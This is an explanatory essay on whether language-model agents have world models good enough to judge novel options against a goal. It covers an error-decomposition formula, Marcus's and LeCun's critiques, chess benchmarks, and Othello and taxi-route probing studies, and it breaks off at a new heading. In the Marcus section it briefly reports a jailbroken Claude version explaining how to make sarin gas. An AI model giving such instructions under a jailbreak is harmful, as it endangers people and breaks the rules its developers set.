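# Whether language-model agents understand the world well enough to judge new options against a stated goal

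## What does judging a new option against a goal require?

A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, a memory and some way to act, such as a command line or access to a company's cloud account. A person gives the agent a stated goal, which is an objective in words, and mostly leaves open how to reach it. On any task of some length, the agent therefore meets novel options, which are actions, or new uses of familiar actions, that neither its instructions nor its training examples cover.

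Researchers disagree about how well language-model agents can judge new options against a goal. Critics say language models lack a stable world model, meaning whatever in a system lets it represent the state of its surroundings (the facts that matter for what happens next) and predict how actions change that state. Others point to structures inside the networks that look like world models, to mathematical results about capable agents, and to rising scores in environments that were new to the agents. How much this evidence counts depends on what judging an option requires.

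### Predicting, assessing, comparing

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill without losing customer data. The company's instructions list one way to do this, deleting temporary files older than a month. The agent finds that two services keep separate copies of what appear to be the same customer files. It could point both services at one copy and delete the other. Deleting files is routine, but nobody has told the agent anything about doing it for this purpose.

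To judge the idea, the agent has to predict what might happen and how likely each outcome is. It has to assess each outcome against the goal. Then it has to compare the result with what its other options offer. The first two steps fit into one formula:

$$p(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,g(s')$$

Let *s* be the present state, *a* the option and *s'* a state that might follow. P(s' | s, a) is the probability that *s'* follows if the agent takes *a* in *s*, and the part of a world model that supplies these probabilities is the transition model. g(s') is 1 if *s'* meets the goal as its author meant it, and 0 otherwise. The agent's task model is its understanding of g, meaning what the stated goal requires and what it rules out. Summing P(s' | s, a) g(s') over every possible *s'* gives p(a), the probability that the option achieves the goal. Comparing options means comparing their values of p(a).

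Some made-up figures for the plan to delete the second copy show how the formula works and how it goes wrong.

| What happens | Agent's estimate | True chance | g, as the company meant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill falls, customer data intact | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Bill falls, some customer data lost | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Bill does not fall | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The agent estimates p(a) = 0.90 when the true value is 0.70. It has read the goal correctly but mispredicted the world, perhaps because it doesn't know that one service writes new records to its own copy every night, so the two copies no longer match. A second agent knows the true chances but ignores the phrase about customer data and counts any fall in the bill as success. It adds 0.70 and 0.26 and gets 0.96. Both agents overrate the same bad option, but the first needs facts about the storage system and the second needs a better reading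 of the instruction.

With hats for the agent's own versions of each quantity, the total error splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\hat p(a)-p(a)=\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P(s' \mid s,a)-P(s' \mid s,a)\right]\hat g(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\hat g(s')-g(s')\right]$$

The left-hand sum is error from the transition model and the right-hand sum is error from the task model. Either error can hide the other. An agent that makes both mistakes at once adds 0.90 and 0.06 to get 0.96, the same as the agent with perfect predictions. Because it counts data loss as success, its badly wrong estimate of the chance of data loss doesn't affect the total. A wrong final score is therefore poor evidence about which part of the judgement failed.

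The formula simplifies in three ways. First, it looks only one step ahead, while real options take many steps. One fix is to let *a* stand for a whole course of action and *s'* for the state at its end. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers another. It treats a goal as a condition on the entire sequence of states and actions, and success as the probability that the sequence meets that condition. Its example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better course depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find anyone.

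The formula also assumes that the agent knows the current state *s*, but the agent has usually seen only part of the situation. The textbook answer is to assign a probability to each state the world might be in, update those probabilities with every observation, and take a weighted average over the possible states. Zhu (2026) sets this out in full in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In the storage case, the agent would assign some probability to the two copies being different. A mistake about the state counts as a world-model error, because even perfect transition probabilities give the wrong answer when applied to the wrong state.

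Finally, g can only be 1 or 0, so it has the same value for a lost customer record as for an unchanged bill, though few companies would consider them equally bad. When some failures are worse than others, g needs graded values, and this changes how good the predictions need to be.

### What people mean by "world model"

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. According to Zhu, it can refer to video generators, learned simulators or predictors of physical dynamics, and some people find an implicit world model even in a policy, a rule that maps a situation and a task directly to an action. Three senses are worth distinguishing for judging options.

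One sense of "world model" is a representation of the present state, such as which files exist, where they are, and which services read them. Researchers who recover a board position from the internal activity of a network trained on game moves use the term this way. Another is a predictor of the effects of actions, the P of the formula. Richens and colleagues use the term only in this sense and define it as an estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error. The third is a lasting store of facts that a system can update, like a company's customer database. This is close to what the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus means in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* when he asks for persistent, stable and updatable representations.

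A system can have a good model in one of these senses and a bad one in another. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the difference with a spectrum of solar system models, which she takes from Jacob Andreas of MIT. At the bottom is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to a fixed list of questions. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where they will be, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Working that out requires a simulator that includes gravity.

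Judging a new option requires predicting what would follow from an action that perhaps nobody has taken. An agent might have learned that the storage bill rises by about three per cent a month. That knowledge is accurate, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to delete the second copy. Zhu makes a corresponding technical distinction between predictors that take the agent's action as an input and predictors that do not. A model that learns from video without any record of who did what can forecast what usually comes next, but it averages over the actions in the data, which limits its use for planning.

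The lasting store matters because an agent makes many judgements in a row. Suppose it repoints one service at step 12 of a job, which leaves the copy it kept as the only live one. If the agent has lost this fact by step 40, it will judge a later deletion as if a spare still existed, however good its transition model is. A harness can keep the store outside the neural network, in a notes file or a database, which leaves the model the smaller job of recording the right facts and looking them up later.

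### From Craik to reinforcement learning, and Brooks's objection

The idea that thinking uses a model is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that one of the most basic properties of thought is its power to predict events, and that nervous systems get this power by imitating outside processes. In his account, a person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates the result back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to the design. Machines could do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level at a given place.

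For Craik, the advantage of a model was that trying an option in it is easier than trying it in reality. A model can help show whether a bridge is strong enough before anyone builds it and sends a train across. A creature that carries a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them". That phrase covers prediction and comparison but barely touches on the goal, which is obvious in examples like the bridge. Craik also wrote that any working model, being an analogy, must break down somewhere, and that it has to match the real process only in the aspects under consideration at the time.

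Early AI researchers took up the approach by writing the models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that could answer questions about blocks on a tabletop, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Such models did not scale to messier settings.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, gave the idea its current mathematical form and made the model something to learn from experience. Its model-based methods estimate P and plan with it, while its model-free methods learn directly which actions bring rewards. Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, combined the two approaches in a system that learned a model of its actions' effects and planned with it, but still acted purely reactively from moment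 to moment. Sutton designed the system to plan with learned models even though he called them "ofttimes incorrect".

The simplest learned transition model is a table of counts. It estimates P(s' | s, a) by dividing the number of times *s'* followed action *a* in state *s* by the number of times anyone tried *a* there. This works well for the monthly deletion of temporary files. For an action that nobody has tried in that state, both counts are zero and the table gives no estimate. Any estimate must then come from knowledge of other cases, such as how file systems behave, what services do when a path changes, and how often two copies that look alike turn out to differ. A habit of doing what worked before also gives no guidance on an untried action. Zhu notes that policies learned purely by imitation depend on how well the demonstrations cover the situations an agent will meet, and that such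 an agent can drift, through its own small errors, into situations the demonstrations barely cover.

This tradition also left the goal out of the learning problem. In Zhu's formulation, as in most, the agent receives its task and a reward function that scores progress, and has to learn only the environment. Zhu acknowledges in a footnote that designing the reward is a separate engineering problem. A language-model agent instead has to reconstruct g from a short written instruction and from what its author evidently took for granted, for example that the services should keep running.

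The best-known dissent came from robotics. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that a robot has little use for an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". He reasoned that the world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot should sense it appropriately and often enough. His group at MIT built robots on this principle. One of them, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, then added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry away, avoiding obstacles without a map.

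Brooks was right that a stored description goes stale, and a software agent can look again with little effort. An early reply to him, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed operating systems and databases as real-world environments in which to study agents. There, an agent can list the files or compare two copies byte by byte instead of relying on what it remembers or assumes. In the storage example, one careful look would remove most of the uncertainty about *s*.

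Looking helps less with P, because an agent can observe what an untried action does only by taking it. Allen could take that risk, since a robot that drifts too near a wall can back off. An agent that deletes the only current copy of a customer's records may have no way to recover them, just as it may be too late to fix Craik's bridge once a train is on it. But an agent can often rehearse on a duplicate of the system, which is also a small-scale model, though it sits outside the agent. Craik's own example was the liner *Queen Mary*, whose designers used a model in a tank. Brooks accepted some internal models too. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later clarification in which he allowed representations that are partial models of the world. The remaining dispute is over how much an agent should represent internally, how much it should look up, and what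 it should try out somewhere safe.

### How good is good enough?

A world model is adequate if it is accurate enough to rank the options at hand correctly for the goal at hand. Completeness cannot be the standard, because no world model is complete.

In the storage-bill example, the agent estimates the success of the familiar option, deleting old temporary files, at 0.80. It has many past cases to draw on, so this estimate is accurate to within 0.03. It estimates the success of the novel option at 0.90. If that estimate is accurate to within 0.05, the true value is between 0.77 and 0.83 for the familiar option and between 0.85 and 0.95 for the novel one. The novel option is then better wherever in these ranges the true values fall, because the gap between the estimates, 0.10, exceeds the sum of the two margins of error, 0.08.

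Suppose instead that the estimate of 0.90 is good only to within 0.20. The true value could then be as low as 0.70, which is where the table above put it, and deleting temporary files would be the better choice. The errors now sum to 0.23, more than twice the gap. In general, if $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the largest errors in the estimates for options *a* and *b*, the agent can rely on its ranking of *b* above *a* when

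$$\hat p(b)-\hat p(a)>e_a+e_b$$

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking that fails it may still be right. In that case the agent has no guarantee, and it should test or ask before it acts.

An agent seldom has to choose at once, so it should consider how uncertain its estimates are as well as which one is highest. Comparing two directories takes seconds, while restoring lost records may be impossible. If the agent did have to choose immediately, and 0.90 was its honest best estimate, the novel option would offer the better chance however rough the figure. Rough estimates also cause a problem when an agent scans many ideas and takes the one with the highest estimate. It will tend to pick an idea whose estimate was too high, so it should trust that estimate less than if it had considered the idea on its own.

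Whether a world model is adequate in this sense depends on both the options and the goal. If a second new plan has an estimated success of 0.89, also accurate to within 0.05, the world model that was accurate enough for the earlier choice can't rank the two new plans. Similarly, an agent that can only predict a cut in the bill of between twelve and eighteen per cent knows enough if any cut will do, but not if the company needs fifteen. Brooks observed that a description of the world in terms of boxes and heights can be enough for reaching some bananas but is no use for deciding whether they are rotten.

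The standard also depends on how serious a failure would be. Suppose a success scores 1, an unchanged bill 0 and lost customer data −5. On the agent's own estimates, the novel option now scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, while the familiar option still scores 0.80, provided that its failures only leave the bill too high. This reverses the ranking, although the predictions haven't changed. The predictions also have to be much more accurate, because each percentage point of probability that moves from success to data loss now lowers the score by 0.06 instead of 0.01. Such harm is often a rare outcome, and a capable agent may never have learned about rare outcomes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is imperfect, or that pursues only goals of limited length, can do well without learning low-probability transitions.

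Predictive accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a world model is adequate. Zhu likewise argues at the end of his survey that a model may predict observations accurately but miss what matters for choosing an action, while a compact model that keeps only the relevant information can support good decisions. He calls a strict version of this idea control sufficiency. A representation is control-sufficient if an agent using it alone can do as well as an agent with the full history. This requirement covers a whole decision problem. Adequacy for the options at hand is a weaker requirement, which an agent may meet in one situation and fail to meet in a later one.

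All of this assumes that the agent has the error figures, which are also estimates. The forecast is 0.90 in both cases above, but one is safe and the other unsafe because of how far the forecast can be off and whether the agent knows it. An adequate world model therefore includes knowledge of its own uncertainty. The agent can also use this knowledge to decide what to do next. If it doubts that the two copies match, it should compare them or do a trial run on a duplicate. If it is unsure whether the company would mind a night of slow service, it should ask the company, because testing can't answer that. An agent that mistakes an error of 0.20 for one of 0.05 will delete the second copy without testing or asking.

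## Why do critics say that language models lack stable world models?

Two of the best-known critics are Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. Both argue that language models lack the world model they need to be reliable, and that training on more text will not give them one. But they define "world model" differently and cite different evidence.

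### Marcus's argument from errors

Marcus argued in June 2025 that language models lack a world model, by which he meant a lasting store of facts that a system keeps up to date. A world model can leave out a lot, but it has to be reliable. One of his examples is an ant, which tracks its position as it wanders and can therefore head straight home. Chess programs have had world models since Alan Turing designed his program in the 1940s. They store which piece is on each square and update that record after every move.

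Marcus's next premise is that a language model, because it is trained to predict text, learns mostly correlations between bits of language. Nobody builds in a record of who did what to whom, and nobody can point to the place in the network that holds everything about a given person, or to a procedure that revises it. Marcus says networks don't develop such a record on their own either. The one possible exception he mentions is a 2023 result about the board game Othello.

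Gary Marcus infers from language models' errors that they lack stable world models. In 2025 a language model described the actor Harry Shearer as British, although Wikipedia and thousands of other pages show that he is American. Marcus argues that a system with a stable entry for Shearer would have looked up his nationality, whereas a language model reconstructs its answer each time from scattered fragments. He gives the same explanation for the *Chicago Sun-Times* summer reading list of 2025, which paired real authors with books that did not exist.

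Chess is Marcus's main example, because its rules are fixed and the training data contain vast numbers of games. Language models play the opening fairly well, since they can copy it, but by the middle of the game they often lose track of the position and make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. In June 2025, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher reported forcing o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, into illegal moves after four and six moves. Marcus concludes that these systems never form a proper model of the board and the rules.

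Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that in December 2025 Marcus said "you can't really align them", because they lack world models. He concludes that language models may invent facts or harm people even when told not to. His example that June was a version of Anthropic's Claude that explained how to make sarin gas after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's rules.

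Some failures fit this explanation, since an agent can't avoid harm that it doesn't foresee. But an agent can also foresee a harm and cause it anyway, so breaking an instruction is weak evidence that it lacks a world model. The sarin case is a poor example for Marcus because a model that can explain the synthesis very probably also has the information that sarin is a weapon.

### What an illegal chess move shows

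To make a legal chess move, a player has to know where the pieces are, know the rules, work out which moves are allowed and write one in the right notation. An illegal move shows that at least one of these steps failed, but not which one. People who know the rules also make illegal moves, often by moving a piece that was shielding their king. One of the o3 errors that Marcus reproduces is of this kind, but a queen jumping over a knight is harder to explain as a slip by a player who knows the rules.

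Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* replies more generally to arguments from silly mistakes. It says that people don't have clean world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, Marcus says he has no interest in a machine that shares such failings, because the point of computers is to do better. It is reasonable to demand that reliability of an agent that works unsupervised, but the demand doesn't support his original claim that the models have no proper world model at all.

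A model might also make illegal moves in a long chess game because it loses track of a piece, even if it applies the rules correctly to the rest. This can happen when it has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) ruled out this explanation by giving models the full position and asking for a single move. The test used 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 reached by random legal moves, and 500 with the pieces scattered at random. The rules were the same throughout, but every model proposed illegal moves at sharply higher rates as the positions became less familiar.

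This is the best chess evidence for Marcus, because a player who applied the rules to the board would not need to have seen similar positions before. But part of the rise may occur because scattering pieces at random can leave the player to move in check, when few moves are legal. The team also ran the newest models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play, although each unit of reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions.

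Some errors that language models make in chess are failures to follow the procedure and can't come from a poor model of the board. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play an opponent that moved at random. On every turn, a model could ask for the current board and a list of all legal moves. Even so, models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9 per cent of their games by repeatedly failing to give a valid response, and reasoning models lost 24.4 per cent that way. A model could avoid losing this way by requesting the list and copying a move from it.

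In the same tests, o3 won all 30 games at medium reasoning effort. Acher had found it easy to push o3 into illegal moves, so the result of such a test depends heavily on what the harness provides. Outside chess, an agent can often look up the current state, as o3 could here, but it can rarely look up a complete list of permitted actions.

### How well do current models play?

Language models have become a good deal better at playing legal chess moves since Marcus first raised the problem in 2023. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o answered 12.7 per cent of 1,000 puzzles with an illegal move, and Claude 3 Opus did so on 46.4 per cent. When Saplin began his tests in 2024, no language model won a game against an opponent that moved at random, even though the models had access to the legal moves. Doroshenko recorded that by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led Saplin's table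 with a rating of 1511, which was 425 points above the previous leader, GPT-5.

The latest figures still show illegal chess moves. A July 2026 summary of the benchmark *ChessBench* (2026) reports that at most 8.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move, or about one move in 450 if a game lasts 40 moves a side. It also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent. The summary presents this as proof that Opus lacked a model of the board, but more than a quarter of its moves were illegal even with the list. These figures need some caution because Claude itself wrote the summary, which does not name the version of Opus.

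*Hallucinations on the Board* (August 2026) categorizes the errors that models make when they comment on chess positions. Open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained network) often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided these errors, but without tools they described plausible lines of play that became inconsistent after several moves. This inconsistency matters more for judging options than an occasional illegal move, because an agent considering an option has to keep track of a situation that doesn't exist yet. Tools for checking the board and the legality of moves removed most of the basic errors, and the remaining ones were mainly about whether a tactic would work.

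None of this evidence shows what the architecture makes impossible. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models of February 2026 play one another. Each model received the position and the move history but no list of legal moves, and it lost if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished with a rating of 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236, on a scale where the weakest model has 0. That gap predicts that Opus would score about two points in a thousand games against Gemini. Both are general-purpose language models, so that alone can't explain Opus's poor play.

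Better scores don't prove that a model has formed a stable representation of the board either. It might have learned more patterns or become better at checking its work. Chess is also a small, fully specified world. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a benchmark built from new positions, describes the broader significance of chess as low.

### LeCun's argument from data and planning

LeCun bases his argument more on what language models learn from and how they choose than on particular errors. He has a stake in the outcome because he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to build an alternative with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

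He set out his argument about data in a 2026 conversation with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends the brain roughly one byte a second along each of about a million nerve fibres. For two eyes this comes to

$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\approx 1.2\times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person roughly 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

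The two totals are about equal, so a difference in quantity can't support the argument. It depends instead on the premise that text leaves out most of what a child sees, such as how things fall, spill or give way when pushed. That premise is plausible for a robot pouring water but less so for an agent managing cloud storage, because programmers have written at length about what happens when someone deletes a file that a service still needs. LeCun himself makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is much of the reasoning.

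*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), a philosophy paper, replies more directly that people write from their own models of the world, mostly to say true things about it, so a system trained on their text can acquire part of those models at second hand. The paper cites a study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with 81.4 per cent accuracy on average, against 63.4 per cent for human experts. It also concedes that language models acquire only partial world models from text, and that current systems can't build a world model through their own contact with the world.

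LeCun also argues that language models don't plan by working out how each action would change the world. In a 2026 interview reported by the Chinese-language news site 鉅亨網, he gave the example of someone about to cross a road, who imagines what would happen by walking now and by waiting a few seconds. A language model can describe what might follow from an action, but in LeCun's view it is repeating patterns from its training text, and when it reasons at length, it compares which passage sounds more like a good plan. As an example, the report describes several models that advised walking to a nearby car wash, which would leave the car behind.

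In the storage example, "point both services at one copy, then delete the other" sounds equally sensible whether or not the copies match. But a model can also reason in words that one service writes to its own copy every night, so the copies differ and deleting one would lose records. Such reasoning predicts consequences, and Craik's account of thought, in which a person reasons from symbols to other symbols, seems to allow for it. The steps must be accurate, though, and the chess commentary shows that they can go wrong after a few moves.

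LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is too strong for chess, at least. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved between 68 and 100 per cent of the puzzles in each of fourteen tactical categories, many of which require anticipating an opponent's reply. The chat version of GPT-5, which answers without long reasoning, solved 28 to 68 per cent. LeCun might class chess with mathematics, as a domain made of symbols. He also calls written-out reasoning a very inefficient way of getting a text predictor to reason, which is a weaker claim than saying that it can't reason.

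### Simulating options and discarding the unsafe ones

LeCun's proposed remedy, which he called *Objective-Driven AI* in a 2024 lecture, starts from the goal. As 鉅亨網 describes it, the system uses a world model to simulate the results of several possible sequences of actions. It discards any that would break a safety constraint and chooses the remaining sequence that comes closest to the goal. A language model would handle communication with people.

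The world model would use LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns an abstract description of a situation and predicts how that description will change, leaving out details that nobody could predict. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on end, an observer knows that it will fall but not in which direction, and a planner often needs to know only that it will fall. One small system of this type, LeWorldModel, succeeded 96 per cent of the time on a simple control task in March 2026. This result is encouraging for robots, but the task is very different from deciding what to do with a company's customer records.

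LeCun says that such a system could not violate its constraints, because they are built into how it chooses. He concedes that it could still fail if the cost function, which scores outcomes, is badly designed (a wrong g in the error formula) or if the world model predicts wrongly (a wrong P). Wrong predictions also weaken the guarantee, because the system checks its constraints against predicted outcomes. Suppose a company forbids any option with more than a 10 per cent chance of losing customer data. The storage agent's plan would pass, because the agent put that chance at 6 per cent, although the true figure was 26 per cent.

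LeCun answers that engineers can find and fix these failures, unlike a language model's fabrications. That should be easier for wrong predictions, which engineers can compare with what happened, than for a bad cost function. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that would give strong reason to expect a highly capable system to stay controllable or care about people. Written goals add a more ordinary difficulty. In LeCun's design, the language model has to interpret a phrase like "without losing customer data" before it can become a constraint, and if the model misinterprets the phrase, the planner will pursue the wrong goal.

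### Where Marcus and LeCun disagree

Marcus agrees with LeCun that the field needs world models but expects LeCun's version to fall short. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, from January 2026, he called it another opaque neural network. He wants explicit, structured knowledge about things like time, space, causes and people that a system can retrieve directly and use in formal reasoning. He had written in June 2025 that a function that predicts the next state is probably not enough. LeCun avoids explicit symbols because he thinks the physical world is continuous and uncertain and doesn't divide neatly into them.

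Each approach suits a different part of judging an option. Once the storage agent has pointed both services at one copy, it is easy to record explicitly that this is now the only live copy, and people can check and correct that record. It is harder to write rules that predict whether the shared copy will slow down under the extra load, and a learned predictor may do better. Marcus favours combining the two, and cites Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluates positions with a neural network but generates its legal moves with ordinary code.

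Neither Marcus nor LeCun thinks that adding tools to a language model solves the problem. Marcus calls web search a partial workaround, and LeCun says that tool calls don't change how the model learns about the world. That criticism of the network is fair, but a person who delegates a task relies on the whole agent, including its tools, and the chess commentary became more accurate once models could query the board.

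Marcus's complaint about opacity is also not enough to prove his point. A network might contain a record even if nobody can point to it, because the record could be hard to locate. To check, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity and test whether what they find affects its answers.

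## Do language models form internal models of the world, and do these survive change?

Marcus mentions a result about the board game Othello as one possible exception to his claim that networks don't develop a world model by themselves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves. They found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and altering it changed the moves the network predicted. Several groups have since tested whether such internal models hold up when the task or the input changes, and often they don't.

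### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person given only a list of moves would therefore have to replay the game to find out what colour the disc on a square is now.

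The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models. It received each game as a string of symbols, one per move, and its only task was to predict the next symbol. Nothing in the data indicated that the symbols stood for squares, that some squares are neighbours, or that discs have colours. The team trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. The first copy's top choice was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the championship copy and 93 per cent for an untrained network.

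Memorized games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the team trained another copy of the model without any of the games that began with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

The team looked for the board using probes, which are small predictors trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Slightly more complex probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the network's seventh layer. On an untrained network, the more complex kind misclassified about 26 per cent.

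The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, linear probes were highly accurate from the fourth layer on. This encoding makes sense because the network predicts moves for both sides and the rule for a legal move is the same for both.

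### Why a readable board may not be in use

A successful probe shows that a small predictor can extract information about the board from the network's activity. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose moves. Because the moves determine the board, any system that retains the moves also retains the board in some form, and the probe may do part of the decoding itself. Even an untrained network passes on traces of the moves, which is why probes of an untrained network did better than guessing that every square was empty.

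Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore changed the activity and watched what happened. They chose one square and adjusted the activity until the probe reported a different colour there:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Here *x* is the activity, *L* measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the altered board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The team had to repeat the adjustment at several layers because later layers partly restored the original colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for unchanged predictions.

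This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal model of the board to predict legal moves. The unreachable positions provide the best evidence, because the training games can't have contained them.

The interventions don't show how the network works out the board. It may apply the general rules of Othello, or it may have learned many local rules, such as "if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 was mine and C4 was theirs, then B4 is now theirs." An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2024 concluded that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics" like this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), gives this reading some support, because linear probes could read the board even from a network with a single layer. One layer can't replay a long game move by move, so it must work out the board in fewer steps.

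The two readings are partly compatible, because a network could work out the board by local rules and then use that board to choose moves. With enough local rules, it would play as well as a network with general rules. The difference would show in positions that the local rules don't cover and in tasks other than predicting legal moves, and an agent judging a new option faces both kinds of case.

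### Taxi routes without a street map

A network can also make legal moves without any model of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. Every column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

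Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. The team took pick-up and drop-off points from real rides and generated routes between them, writing each route as a start, a destination and a string of compass directions. They trained transformers on these routes without giving them a map. The routes were of three kinds: the shortest ones, the shortest ones after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

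Between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were legal on trips absent from their training data, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from a network's internal activity in more than 90 per cent of cases. This is the same kind of evidence that probes gave for Othello, and by that standard the networks had a model of the taxi's location.

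The team then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are bound for the same destination, any sequence of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other. The first test takes pairs of such routes and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The network allows a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. It fails the pair if it allows even one continuation after only one of the routes.

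The second test compares two taxis in different situations and checks whether the network identifies the sequences of turns that are legal for one but not the other. These sequences may need to be several turns long, because two corners can allow the same next turn and differ only in which later turns are legal.

| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Legal routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
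|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. Their method used real streets where possible and added a false street only when a route required one. Even the map for the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added them to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

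The last three columns of the table show what happened when the taxi had to leave its planned route. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says accuracy falls to 67 per cent when 1 per cent of the streets are closed, but the experiment changed individual turns and closed no street for good. Each time the network chose a turn, there was a 1 per cent chance that the researchers would replace it with another legal turn, and the network had to continue from there.

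With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would include at least one, because the shortest routes contain about 41 symbols on average. The share of legal routes fell by almost the same amount, from 99 to 69 per cent, which suggests that a single detour usually caused the network to produce an illegal route.

The network trained on random walks is an important exception. It failed half of the same-place tests and its map was badly wrong, yet it handled a detour at every second turn almost perfectly. So an incoherent map can be good enough for a task. The networks trained on shortest routes had never seen a taxi off course, whereas random walks go everywhere. The team found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves when the researchers replaced some of its choices, while the one trained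 on championship games failed almost at once.

The study tested large language models in one experiment, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it gave the same answer for both about which further clues were possible in only 21 per cent of cases. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so in 53 per cent. All eight are now at least two years old.

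### Testing what a network learns from a few examples

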